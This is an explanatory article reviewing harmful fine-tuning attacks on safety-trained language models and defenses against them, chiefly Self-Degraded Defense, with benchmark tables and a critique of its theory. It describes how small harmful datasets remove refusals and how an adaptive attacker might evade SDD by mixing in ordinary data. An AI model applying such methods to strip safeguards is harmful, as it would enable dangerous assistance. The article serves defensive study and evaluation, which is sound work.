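# Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) and Related Defenses Against Harmful Fine-Tuning, and How They Are Tested Against Adaptive Attackers

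## What harmful fine-tuning does and what a defense can promise

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model on harmful question-and-answer pairs, so that the model complies with dangerous requests it used to refuse. Some papers call it malicious fine-tuning. It is mainly a concern for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), since anyone can then retrain the model without oversight. It is also a concern for fine-tuning services, where customers supply data and the provider runs the training. Researchers have proposed dozens of defenses, most of which aim to keep the model refusing harmful requests after such training. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead designed Self-Degraded Defense (SDD) so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general ability.

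### How refusals go in and come out

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, usually by combining two techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect prompts paired with the answers the model should give (here, refusals) and adjust the model's parameters until those answers become likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well on a measure of human preference.

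Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the current parameters $\theta$. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum; an unlikely token adds a lot. Each training step computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and moves the parameters a little way downhill. Nothing in this procedure is specific to refusals. Put harmful answers in place of the refusals and the same procedure is harmful fine-tuning.

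Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the model's original parameters and trains small add-ons to some of its weight matrices. Each add-on is the product of two thin matrices. Training this way takes far fewer computing resources, and many of the experiments on attacks and defenses use it.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that a little fine-tuning can undo safety training because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful instructions, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version of the same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when every answer was forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, a sentence that starts as a refusal tends to continue as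 one, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. The two models' token probabilities on harmful answers fit this account, since they differ much more at the first few positions than later on.

A refusing model also has its highest loss on a harmful answer at those opening tokens, so harmful fine-tuning changes the model's predictions there first and most. When the same team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful pairs, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The change also extends beyond the training examples. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the loss on harmful answers outside the training set fell along with the loss on those in it.

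Two papers from October 2023 showed how little data and money the attack required. *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 100 examples and less than an hour on one graphics processor to attack each of eight chat models from five organizations. On questions from categories that the training examples left out, the models gave violating answers between 0% and 25.5% of the time before the attack and between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, 50 examples were enough to reach 93%. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) did much the same through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Training on ten examples, for under 20 cents, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

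Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters, searching over settings for each pairing of model and attack. It measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while the model kept at least nine-tenths of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

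Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is not openly harmful. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that a single pass over Alpaca, a standard set of everyday instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 0.3% to 16.1%. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that harmful and harmless data can have this effect for the same reason, because both can teach the model to move from refusing to complying. When they trained three safety-trained models on harmless requests that a model tends to refuse, paired with harmless answers, the models became more willing to comply with harmful requests. This happened only when the gap between the initial refusal and the target answer was large and the model could not close it with a superficial shortcut.

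### Who controls the training

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender of an open-weight model can act only before release, while the attacker controls every later update, including the data, the loss function, the training settings and when to stop. The attacker can also inspect the released model before deciding how many resources to commit, so a defender cannot win simply by training for longer. Chen and colleagues conclude that rules about how people may train the model cannot be enforced, and that any protection must already be in the parameters at release. Defenders do assume that the attacker lacks the resources to train a comparable model from scratch, because an attacker who could do so would not need theirs.

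A fine-tuning service reverses most of this. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer uploads a dataset, some fraction of which is harmful, but does not control the training algorithm or its settings. (In OpenAI's 2023 service, customers could change only the number of passes over the data.) The provider can filter the data, mix in safety examples, alter the training procedure, or inspect the result before anyone uses it. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) assumes the same division of control.

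The provider is also constrained, however, because customers pay for a model that has learned their task. Many customers who upload harmful examples do so by accident. Huang and colleagues also consider a customer who uploads them deliberately to frame the provider, which would face legal risk because the harmful answers would come from its servers.

A defense that works in a fine-tuning service may be useless for open weights. Hossain and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act before the model becomes available for fine-tuning, during fine-tuning, or afterwards. Defenses that act during or after fine-tuning require the provider to control the process, and someone retraining a downloaded model can leave them out. Only defenses built in beforehand apply to both services and open weights.

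OpenAI is winding down the best-known fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organizations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start training since May 7, 2026, and active customers will lose the option on January 6, 2027. The software company Tessl notes that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock still offer managed fine-tuning to businesses.

### A useful attack needs a model that is harmful and capable

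A model that no longer refuses harmful requests but writes nonsense is useless to an attacker who wants help with a weapon. Zloczower and colleagues describe what the attacker needs using two quantities, both of which must be low. Harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is the model's average prediction error on harmful answers, meaning answers that fulfil a harmful request. Capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is its average prediction error on ordinary tasks.

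The 2023 attacks met the second requirement, that the model keep its general ability, with little extra effort. Yang and colleagues' attack lowered Llama-2-13B-Chat's average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and language only from 55.8 to 55.1. However, when Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful settings without limiting lost ability, some of the resulting models scored as very harmful but were too degraded to be of much practical use. Hossain and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability.

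The attacker needs a model that is both compliant and capable, so a defender can try to deny either. An anchoring defense is meant to keep harmful loss high, so that the model does not become harmful even after the attacker trains it. A self-destruction defense lets harmful loss fall but makes the model worse at everything as it becomes more compliant. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and classed twelve as anchoring and three, including SDD, as self-destruction, though they note that a single method can pursue both aims. Chen and colleagues describe their version as a relaxed safety goal, in which the attacked model no longer has to refuse as long as it does not produce harmful answers. A model that cannot follow any instructions meets that goal.

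The two promises require different evidence, although a harmful model with its abilities intact refutes both. A fall in harmful loss counts against an anchoring defense, but it is little evidence about a self-destruction defense until someone has measured capability at the same point in the attack. Low harmfulness after an attack is also ambiguous, because a model that still refuses and a model that babbles can both score near zero. A self-destruction defense has to cause a collapse that would not otherwise have happened. Since fine-tuning can reduce a model's abilities even without a defense, the comparison has to include a control, which is the same model attacked in the same way without the defense. Yang and colleagues' figures suggest that this control may lose almost no ability.

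Researchers mostly report test scores rather than the losses themselves. Four datasets come up again and again:

- BeaverTails is a collection of harmful questions, sorted by type of harm, with safe and harmful answers. It supplies training data for attacks and defenses, and its held-out questions serve as a test.
- AdvBench is a set of harmful requests for measuring how often a model complies. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, use it alongside BeaverTails.
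- Alpaca consists of everyday instructions with answers, and stands in for ordinary use, either as harmless training data or as a check that a model still follows instructions.
- MMLU is an exam on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level, and the usual measure of general knowledge.

### What a complete claim has to cover

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) lists the conditions under which a model counts as immunized. They are meant to rule out models that could pass a harmfulness test despite being useless from the start or resisting only the exact examples used to build the defense.

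Resistance comes first. Let $f$ be a measure of harmfulness, $\phi$ the highest level the defender will accept, and $M^*_t$ the defended model after $t$ steps of harmful training. Strong resistance means that

$$f(M^*_t) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } t,$$

however long the attacker goes on. Weak resistance means that the model stays under the threshold for some number of steps, which the defender tries to push beyond what the attacker can afford. No experiment of finite length can establish strong resistance. It can refute it, or it can support weak resistance up to the attack budget tried, that is, the amount of data, training and searching that the test allowed. Much also hangs on $\phi$. Rosati and colleagues recommend the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. They mention a laxer standard, on which the defended model only has to end up less harmful than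 an attacked undefended one, and say that it should not count as an actual defense.

Stability requires the defended model, as released, to do about as well on harmless tasks as the undefended one. Generalization requires the resistance to hold against harmful data that the defender did not have. In the in-domain case, which is easier, the attacker's examples are new but similar in kind to the defender's. In the cross-domain case they are of a different kind, such as harmful questions and answers used to attack a defense built on toxic text. Trainability requires harmless fine-tuning to still work, in about the same number of steps as before. Rosati and colleagues make trainability optional, since a model that nobody can retrain is still protected, but they warn that users with harmless purposes would then have a reason to remove the defense. They also ask defenders to test against adaptive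 attackers, who design their attacks with knowledge of the defense.

Recent work still uses these terms. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) aims to slow harmful fine-tuning while keeping benign utility and trainability. The terms differ slightly for fine-tuning services, where Huang and colleagues use "stability" to mean performance on the customer's own task after fine-tuning. This is closer to trainability, and a defense for such a service can hardly treat it as optional.

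Self-destruction fits these conditions awkwardly. A ruined model produces nothing harmful, so it passes the resistance test, and stability applies only to the model as released, so a later collapse does not violate it. None of the four conditions covers what the model can still do after an attack. SDD and its relatives make their whole claim about this, so a test of them has to measure it as well. Trainability is harder to meet, because the model must collapse after harmful fine-tuning but keep working for a customer who trains it on recipes or legal forms. If Wang and colleagues are right that some harmless datasets teach the same move from refusal to compliance, harmful and harmless data are less distinct than their labels suggest, and an honest user could trigger the collapse.

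## How SDD builds its data, trains the model and was first tested

SDD relies on its training data alone to make harmful fine-tuning affect the model differently from harmless fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues pair each harmful question with a good answer to some other question, then train the model on these pairs in the ordinary way, with no special loss function or simulated attack. An attacker who later trains the model to give harmful answers has to train it away from those good answers, and Chen and colleagues expect the model to lose general ability in the process.

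### Pairing harmful questions with unrelated answers

The questions come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels. Chen and colleagues take only harmful questions, without their answers. They sample equally from 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violations, financial crime, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. This gives them about 8,000 questions, or about 570 per category.

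SDD takes its answers from Alpaca and from LIMA, a small collection of carefully chosen instructions and answers, and drops the instructions. A program then pairs each harmful question with one of these answers at random. One practical advantage is that the defender never has to collect or write a harmful answer, which rehearsing the attack during training would require.

One of the pairs that Chen and colleagues print begins with a request for advice on how to cyberbully a child. The random draw gives it a short biography that opens "J.K. Rowling is a British author", originally the answer to some quite different instruction. The pair then goes through a relevance check. SentenceBERT, a model that turns a piece of text into a vector, processes the question and the answer. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, so the program computes the cosine of the angle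 between the question's vector $u$ and the answer's vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The cosine is high when the two texts are about the same subject. A novelist's biography has little to do with bullying, so the program keeps this pair. If it had drawn a passage about how teenagers harass each other online, the cosine would probably have been above the threshold, and the program would have drawn another answer. Chen and colleagues do not give the threshold.

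The check is meant to catch harmful questions that happen to be paired with relevant answers. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question about making a bomb paired with a passage on explosives chemistry, which would train the model to answer the question. They acknowledge that such matches must be rare in collections of everyday instructions, but the check takes very little effort.

### Training on the pairs

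SDD then fine-tunes the model on these pairs with ordinary supervised learning, using the harmful question as the prompt and the unrelated answer as the target. In the example, each step on this pair makes the Rowling biography slightly more likely as a reply to the cyberbullying question. Because the matching was random, no rule connects particular questions with particular answers. Short of memorizing the pairs, about the best the model can do is learn to respond to a harmful question with a well-written answer about something else. The released model should therefore change the subject when asked for something harmful, and answer normally when asked for a biography of Sherlock Holmes, one of the test questions Chen and colleagues show.

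Training lasts 500 steps with 24 pairs in each, which is about one and a half passes over the data. The learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, is $5\times10^{-7}$. Qi and colleagues used a rate a hundred times higher in their 2023 attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, though for only 5 to 50 steps.

A developer can apply SDD after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the model already refuses harmful requests, however, SDD replaces some of that protection. Llama-2-7B-Chat would normally open its reply to the cyberbullying question with something like "I cannot". Making "J.K. Rowling" a more likely opening makes the others, including refusals, less likely. The tests therefore have to show how well the replacement works before any attack.

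### A variant that refuses first

Most people who work on AI safety would rather have a model openly decline a harmful request than change the subject. Chen and colleagues accept this and offer a variant, SDD_reject, which begins every answer in the training set with the same two sentences, in which the model refuses for ethical reasons and says that it has given an irrational answer. The response to the cyberbullying question would then be a refusal and a warning, followed by the Rowling biography. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

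Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer explicitly refused the request. SDD_reject refused more often than plain SDD or the undefended model, and was about as harmless as plain SDD after an attack. They still list the behavior as a limitation, because people who decline a request don't usually then talk about something else.

The added refusal probably contributes little to the defense. Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's predictions first and most at the start of an answer, where SDD_reject puts its refusal. If the attacker removes the refusal through training, the protection has to come from the unrelated answer that follows, as in plain SDD.

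### What SDD is supposed to guarantee

Before an attack, the SDD-trained model should give no harmful answers and should be as capable as the original. It should stay capable after harmless fine-tuning but become incapable after harmful fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues make the strong claim that any attempt at harmful fine-tuning will leave the model unable to fulfil any instruction.

The parts about capability are easier to check when written out. Let $C$ be a measure of general ability, $\theta_0$ the original model and $\theta_S$ the same model after SDD training. Let $B(\cdot)$ stand for harmless fine-tuning and $A(\cdot)$ for harmful fine-tuning. The claim requires

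$$C(\theta_S)\approx C(\theta_0),\qquad C(B(\theta_S))\approx C(B(\theta_0)),\qquad C(A(\theta_S))\ll C(A(\theta_0)).$$

The inequality on the right compares two attacked models. Chen and colleagues instead compare the attacked SDD model with unattacked models, which shows that ability fell but not whether SDD caused the drop.

They also concede that the attacker's training makes harmful answers more likely for the questions in the attacker's own dataset. The promised collapse applies to harmful questions that the attacker did not train on. This does the defender little harm, because the attacker already has answers to the training questions. A fair test therefore has to use new questions.

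### Harmful answers after up to 100 examples

Chen and colleagues tested SDD on Llama-2-7B, which is only pretrained, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which also has safety training. They attacked each with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples from AdvBench. SDD's questions come from BeaverTails, so the attacks used different data from the defense, although it was similar in kind.

The scoring follows the benchmark from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, which has 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 receives the policy, the instruction, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and rates the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Researchers report the mean score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that score 5.

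The comparison includes five other methods. SimPO is a general method for training a model toward preferred answers and is not designed to resist fine-tuning. The method Chen and colleagues call DeepAlign extends safety training beyond the first few tokens of an answer. T-Vaccine and Booster add disturbances during safety training so that the model learns to withstand them. TAR trains the model against simulated attacks. Chen and colleagues ran T-Vaccine and Booster only on the pretrained model, and TAR only on the chat model. Each entry below gives the mean score and then the harmfulness rate.

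| Model and method | Before attack | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | | |
| Undefended | 3.17 / 26.7% | 3.97 / 56.7% | 3.63 / 46.7% | 3.38 / 43.3% |
| SimPO | 3.53 / 40.0% | 4.03 / 50.0% | 3.80 / 46.7% | 4.23 / 63.3% |
| DeepAlign | 2.88 / 18.1% | 4.00 / 50.0% | 3.97 / 42.4% | 3.97 / 42.4% |
| T-Vaccine | 2.43 / 16.6% | 3.23 / 33.3% | 3.86 / 46.7% | 3.23 / 26.7% |
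| Booster | 1.26 / 0% | 4.13 / 66.7% | 4.17 / 60.0% | 3.86 / 53.3% |
| SDD | 2.39 / 15.1% | 2.66 / 15.1% | 2.67 / 21.2% | 2.97 / 18.1% |
| **Llama-2-7B-Chat** | | | | |
| Undefended | 1.06 / 0.3% | 3.58 / 50.0% | 4.52 / 80.3% | 4.54 / 80.0% |
| SimPO | 1.01 / 0% | 1.14 / 3.9% | 1.77 / 12.7% | 3.02 / 34.2% |
| DeepAlign | 1.57 / 0% | 1.00 / 0% | 2.14 / 14.2% | 3.43 / 42.7% |
| TAR | 1.26 / 3.3% | 4.30 / 56.7% | 3.70 / 33.3% | 4.30 / 60.0% |
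| SDD | 2.14 / 0% | 2.14 / 0% | 2.57 / 0% | 1.57 / 0% |

SDD had the lowest harmfulness rate after every attack, although DeepAlign tied with it on the chat model after ten examples. SDD's rate on the chat model stayed at zero throughout, while the undefended model gave answers with the top harmfulness score 80% of the time after 100 examples.

The rate counts only answers that score above 4, so, as Chen and colleagues note, a rate of 0% does not mean that no responses were harmful. SDD does less well on mean scores, where lower is better. Before any attack, the SDD chat model averages 2.14, against 1.06 for the original. DeepAlign and SimPO both have lower means than SDD after ten examples and after 50. SDD has the lowest mean only after 100 examples.

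The higher starting score has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4, the judge, may give some points to an answer that changes the subject instead of refusing or helping. Or SDD training may have weakened the original refusals enough to let some partly harmful answers through. The averages fit both explanations. A developer could ignore the first, but would not want to release a chat model that had become less safe.

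The first part of the claim is more clearly false for the pretrained model. With SDD and no attack, 15.1% of its answers get the top harmfulness score, which is better than the undefended model's 26.7% but well short of harmless. Booster starts at 0% on the same model but rises to 66.7% after ten examples. SDD's advantage on this model is that attacks hardly change its percentage.

Chen and colleagues do not state how many answers they graded for each row, but the figures suggest that the number varied. SimPO's rates on the attacked chat model match 13, 42 and 113 answers out of 330, so that row is consistent with the full benchmark. TAR's four rates are all multiples of 1/30. SDD's four mean scores on the chat model all match multiples of 1/7 to two decimal places (15/7, 15/7, 18/7 and 11/7), and so do DeepAlign's. This pattern would be expected if each average covered only seven answers,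 whereas 330 answers would be unlikely to produce it every time.

If the sample was only seven answers, the row of zeros is weak evidence. A model that gave a top-scored answer 35% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of giving none in seven tries. The results on the pretrained model look somewhat firmer. The rates are consistent with samples of 33 answers for SDD and 30 for the undefended model. If those were the sample sizes, 17 of the undefended model's 30 answers got the top score after the ten-example attack, compared with 5 of 33 with SDD, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

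All eight figures for the undefended chat model are identical to those that Qi and colleagues published for it in 2023, so Chen and colleagues probably copied the row instead of running the attack again. Qi and colleagues took their harmful examples from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected by having people try to provoke harmful answers, and added an instruction telling the model always to carry out the user's requests. Chen and colleagues name AdvBench as their attack data. If the row is a copy, the 80% and the 0% come from different attacks, and some of the difference between them may be due to the attack data. This problem does not affect the undefended pretrained model, because the 2023 study did not report on it.

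### General ability before and after an attack

SDD's distinctive claim is about how fine-tuning affects a model's general ability, which Chen and colleagues measured with MMLU and OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science. For harmless fine-tuning they used ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT, and for harmful fine-tuning they again used AdvBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers and includes rows for the two controls that they did not report.

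| | Llama-2-7B: MMLU | Llama-2-7B: OpenBookQA | Chat: MMLU | Chat: OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 38.87 | 31.40 | 46.35 | 33.40 |
| SDD | 45.78 | 31.80 | 47.04 | 33.00 |
| SDD after harmless fine-tuning | 45.93 | 32.60 | 49.14 | 35.00 |
| SDD after harmful fine-tuning | 25.79 | 13.40 | 29.33 | 13.80 |
| Undefended after harmless fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
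| Undefended after harmful fine-tuning | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The first requirement, that SDD leave the released model's ability intact, looks well supported. On the chat model, SDD changes both scores by less than one point. The pretrained model gains seven points on MMLU, possibly because it had never learned to answer instructions and SDD's training data is full of well-formed answers. Chen and colleagues report that later harmful fine-tuning cut the pretrained model's MMLU score by 33%, but they measure from the undefended model's 38.87. The cut is 44% when measured from the SDD model's 45.78.

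Harmless fine-tuning did no damage on these tests either, and most scores rose a little. But this is only one dataset, and general exams do not show whether the model learned the user's intended task. Chen and colleagues also give no harmfulness scores after harmless fine-tuning. A developer would want those, because ordinary instruction data can weaken a chat model's safety training and might also weaken SDD's training to change the subject.

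After harmful fine-tuning, the chat model's score drops from 47.04 to 29.33 on MMLU and from 33.00 to 13.80 on OpenBookQA. Both tests have four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The pretrained model scores 25.79 on MMLU, which means the test detects essentially no remaining ability. On OpenBookQA, both the chat and pretrained models score far below 25%, so they systematically favored wrong options. This can happen when a test compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each possible answer.

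The results don't include a control, the undefended model after the same attack, so they don't show how much of the fall to about 29 on MMLU was due to SDD. Nearly all of it would be due to SDD if the undefended chat model had stayed near 46, and none of it if that model had also fallen to about 29. Yang and colleagues' 2023 results make it plausible that the undefended model would have stayed near 46, but their model, data and training were different. For this reason, Zloczower and colleagues also attacked the undefended model with the same recipe when they later retested SDD.

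Chen and colleagues also do not say how many AdvBench examples they used before measuring ability, or how long they trained, so we cannot tell whether the collapse happened in the attacks with 10, 50 and 100 examples. The low harmfulness in those tests could have another cause. After ten examples, the SDD chat model's mean score and the pretrained model's harmfulness rate are exactly the same as before the attack. Perhaps such a short attack left the models' abilities intact, and they kept changing the subject as before. In that case SDD would be working as an anchoring defense when the attacker uses few examples, and whether it destroys the model when the attacker uses more would be a separate question.

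The sample answers that Chen and colleagues print are consistent with both effects. The attacked model still gave an irrelevant answer to a simple harmful question, which a persistent tendency to change the subject would explain. It also could not do a task about breaking into a computer, which required some skill. Lost ability would explain that failure.

The exams only roughly indicate what an attacker could still get from the model, because they measure how often it picks the right option, while an attacker wants usable written instructions. A model that scores at chance on MMLU is unlikely to help much with a difficult task, but it might still produce harmful material that takes little knowledge, such as abuse or simple propaganda. Several of SDD's 14 categories consist largely of such material.

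### Larger attacks and other models

The benchmark from 2023 goes up to 100 attack examples, so Chen and colleagues ran a larger test using BeaverTails-Evaluation, a set of questions for measuring how harmless a model's answers are. They report that SDD still protected the chat model when the attacker had 20 times as much data, while the undefended model did badly. This version of SDD seems to have used 500 AdvBench questions, and the attacker up to about 10,000 examples. If so, SDD withstood the larger attack with much less training data than the 8,000 pairs in the main method. That would be an encouraging sign that SDD needs little data, but it would also make the test harder to combine with the others.

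Chen and colleagues also applied SDD to Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and to GLM-3, with 6 billion, and again found that it kept answers more harmless after an attack. These models come from different developers, so the effect does not seem to be specific to Llama 2. However, all four models are small, and the researchers explain that 7 billion parameters was the most they had the resources to fine-tune. A larger model might have more room to learn harmful answers without losing its other abilities, but these experiments do not test that.

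The tests of larger attacks and additional models report harmlessness. This is enough to support Chen and colleagues' relaxed safety goal, but it gives little evidence of self-destruction, since a model that keeps changing the subject would score well without having lost any ability. The evidence that SDD ruins an attacked model therefore consists of the four scores on two versions of Llama-2-7B.

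None of the attackers in these tests adapted to SDD. Chen and colleagues' threat model allows any data and any loss function, but the attacker in the experiments trained only on harmful examples and varied only their number. An attacker who knew that SDD works by damaging general ability would have an obvious reason to mix ordinary questions and answers into the training data, to keep or restore that ability.

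## Whether SDD's theory supports its claim

Chen and colleagues give two theoretical arguments that harmful fine-tuning should ruin a model trained with SDD, but neither establishes the claim. The first is a pair of theorems about a simplified classifier, which show that general ability can fall after an attack, but not that it will, or by how much. The second treats the attack as a competition between the harmful answer and the unrelated good answer that SDD taught the model to give. This argument is about answers to harmful questions, while the claim is about the model's other abilities.

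### A classifier in place of a language model

The simplified model comes from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), which tries to explain why averaging the parameters of two image classifiers often improves accuracy on unfamiliar images. An input is a collection of features, each of which points to one of $K$ classes. An invariant feature always points to the right class, while a spurious feature does so in the training data but may not elsewhere. For example, if a classifier has to tell dogs, cows and camels apart, the animal's shape is invariant and the background is spurious. If the cows in the training pictures all stand on grass, a dog on grass will look a little like a cow to the classifier.

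Outside the training data, each spurious feature still points to the right class with probability $1-p$. With probability $p$, it points to a class chosen at random from all $K$, which may be the right one.

A classifier $f=(\Phi,w)$ consists of a selector $\Phi$, which is a list of zeros and ones that picks out the features to use, and $w$, which turns the sum of those features into a score for each class. Chen and colleagues treat a language model as such a classifier. They consider only its accuracy outside the training data, reasoning that people use language models for tasks that the training did not cover. They also adopt two of Lin and colleagues' assumptions, that the features contain little noise and that they are orthogonal, so one feature does not interfere with another.

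Their own assumption describes the attack. Let $\bar f$ be the original model, $\tilde f$ the attacked model and $f^*$ a near-optimal harmful model. For some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

$$\tilde\Phi=\lambda\bar\Phi+(1-\lambda)\Phi^*,\qquad \tilde w=\lambda\bar w+(1-\lambda)w^*.$$

The attacked model is therefore a mixture, where $\lambda$ is the original model's share. Chen and colleagues say this matches the intuition behind optimization, but they do not test it on a language model. Their wording also implies that $f^*$ is near-optimal on whichever task a theorem is about, which for general ability would make the harmful model at least about as good as the original. The theorems make sense only if $f^*$ is the model that does best on the attacker's harmful data, which is how the rest of the paper uses it.

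### The two theorems

The theorems depend on how many features of each kind the models use:

- $\bar n_v$ and $\bar n_s$ are the numbers of invariant and spurious features in the original model.
- $n_v^*$ and $n_s^*$ are the same numbers for the harmful model.
- $n_{vo}^*$ and $n_{so}^*$ are the numbers of invariant and spurious features that both models use.

These counts determine a score for the original model and a score for the mixture. Let $m_v=\bar n_v+n_v^*$ and $m_s=\bar n_s+n_s^*$ be the two models' counts added together. The scores are then

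$$s_{\text{orig}}=\frac{\bar n_v+(1-p)\bar n_s}{\sqrt{\bar n_s}},$$

$$s_{\text{mix}}=\frac{m_v+2n_{vo}^*+(1-p)(m_s+2n_{so}^*)}{\sqrt{m_s+14n_{so}^*}}.$$

The numerator of $s_{\text{orig}}$ is the right class's expected lead over a wrong one. An invariant feature adds 1 to that lead, and a spurious feature adds $1-p$ on average. The denominator reflects how much the lead varies, and only spurious features make it vary. The 2 and 14 in $s_{\text{mix}}$ appear because an equal mixture gives a shared feature four times the weight of an unshared one.

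An increasing function $F_p$ turns a score $s$ into an accuracy. Each of the $K-1$ wrong classes has a normal variable with mean $s$, which is positive when the right class ranks above that wrong class. These variables are correlated, and $F_p(s)$ is the probability that they are all positive.

Theorem 1 is about safety. Writing $\xi_A$ for accuracy on the task of giving well-aligned responses, it states that

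$$\xi_A(\tilde f)-\xi_A(\bar f)\le F_p(s_{\text{mix}})-F_p(s_{\text{orig}}).$$

Chen and colleagues argue that harmful fine-tuning works on ordinary models because a well-aligned model uses many invariant and few spurious features for this task, while the harmful model uses many spurious ones. The right-hand side is then likely to be negative, so the attack makes the model less safe.

Theorem 2 applies the same bound to general ability, $\xi_G$, with the counts now referring to features that help or hurt on general tasks. It states that there are some parameter settings, with $\bar n_v>n_v^*$ and $\bar n_s<n_s^*$, for which

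$$\xi_G(\tilde f)<\xi_G(\bar f).$$

According to the theorem, general ability can fall after the attack if the original model has more reliable features and fewer unreliable ones than the harmful model. The theorem does not guarantee a fall in every such case.

### What Theorem 2 proves

Because $F_p$ is increasing, the proof only needs a case in which $s_{\text{mix}}<s_{\text{orig}}$. Chen and colleagues first replace $n_v^*$ with the larger $\bar n_v$, which is a valid step. They then compare the numerators alone, and say that it is easy to find counts for which

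$$2\bar n_v+2n_{vo}^*+(1-p)(m_s+2n_{so}^*)<\bar n_v+(1-p)\bar n_s.$$

Subtracting the right-hand side from both sides leaves

$$(1-p)(n_s^*+2n_{so}^*)+\bar n_v+2n_{vo}^*<0.$$

No counts satisfy this, because none of the terms on the left can be negative. The published proof therefore fails at its last step. But the inequality it was meant to prove can still hold, because the mixture also has a larger denominator.

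Chen and colleagues give no numerical examples. The cases below are new calculations from their formulas, not results from their paper. Take $p=0.5$ and no shared features, and let the original model have 10 invariant features and 1 spurious one, and the harmful model 5 and 30. Then

$$s_{\text{mix}}=\frac{0.5\times31+15}{\sqrt{31}}\approx5.5,\qquad s_{\text{orig}}=\frac{0.5\times1+10}{\sqrt1}=10.5.$$

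The mixture has the lower score, as the theorem requires. Other counts that meet both of the theorem's conditions give different results:

| $p$ | Original: invariant, spurious | Harmful: invariant, spurious | $s_{\text{mix}}$ | $s_{\text{orig}}$ | Does the bound guarantee a fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 1 | 5, 30 | 5.5 | 10.5 | Yes, but a negligible one |
| 0.5 | 10, 10 | 9, 11 | 6.4 | 4.7 | No |
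| 0.5 | 10, 1 | 5, 400 | 10.8 | 10.5 | No |
| 1 | 5, 4 | 0, 396 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Yes, from nearly 100% to 46% |

The second row shows that the stated conditions are not enough. The bound is above the original model's accuracy, so it does not imply that accuracy would fall. For an equal mixture, Lin and colleagues' formula gives the exact accuracy, not just an upper limit, so in this case the theory predicts that the attack would slightly improve general ability.

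Lin and colleagues set out to explain such improvements. When two models use equally many features and share none, mixing them multiplies the score by $\sqrt2$, because their unreliable features seldom all point to the same wrong class. They report a similar effect in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Averaging its pretrained and fine-tuned versions gave 63.0% accuracy across five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 58.1% and 53.8% for the two versions alone. In their theory, mixing hurts when one model is much weaker than the other. SDD would therefore need the harmful model to be much worse at general tasks, which the theorem's conditions do not require.

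The third row is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation of Theorem 1, which is that a large $n_s^*$ causes the damage. When $p$ is below 1, a spurious feature still favors the correct class more often than it favors any particular wrong class, so a very large number of these features makes the mixture accurate again.

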